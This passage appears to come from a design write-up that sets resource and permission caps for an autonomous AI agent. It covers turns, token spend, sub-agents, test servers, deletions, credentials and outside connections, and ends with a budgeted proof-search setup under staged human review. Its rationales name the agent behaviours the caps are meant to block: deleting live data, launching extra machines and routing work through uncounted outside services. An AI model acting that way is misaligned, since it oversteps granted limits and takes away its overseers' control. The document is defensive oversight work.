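| Turns | Automatic review at 240, stop at 600 | Problems are more common in long runs, and 600 is 2.5 times the 99th percentile |
| Token bill | $40, reserved before each call | This is 2.5 times $16, which leaves room for difficult repairs and generous reservations |
| Sub-agents | Four in total, sharing the same turns and token budget | Delegated thinking then counts as the agent's own |
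| Test servers | Three at $0.50 an hour, shut down at 6 a.m., for a total of $12 | The tests need three machines, and the cap also limits any search the agent runs on them |
| Purchases | $0 | Repairs don't require any |
| Deleted records | No limit in a test copy, zero in the live database | The company can replace the test copy but might not recover all the live data |
| Permissions | Edit one repository, with no new keys or roles | The agent doesn't need wider access |
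| Outside connections | The package server only | This blocks free services that could do uncounted work |

If the reservations are high enough and the servers shut down on time, the agent costs at most $52 a night, or $1,560 over 30 nights. The effect caps follow Mateusz's advice to set stricter limits outside the domain. The agent can do anything to the test copy but can't delete anything from the live database.

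These settings would allow the test repair and block the database deletion. The indexing agent could start at most three servers. The proof search would run out of turns or money long before it finished, so it needs a different configuration.

For a proof search, the company could remove the turn limit and let the agent spend much more on tokens, while giving it one machine, no outside connections and only the credentials it needs to run. If each line of Lean takes 10 tokens, writing 17.4 million lines would cost about $7,000 at Fable 5.2's price, not counting failed attempts. The company could release the money $1,000 at a time and have someone check the agent's progress before each payment.
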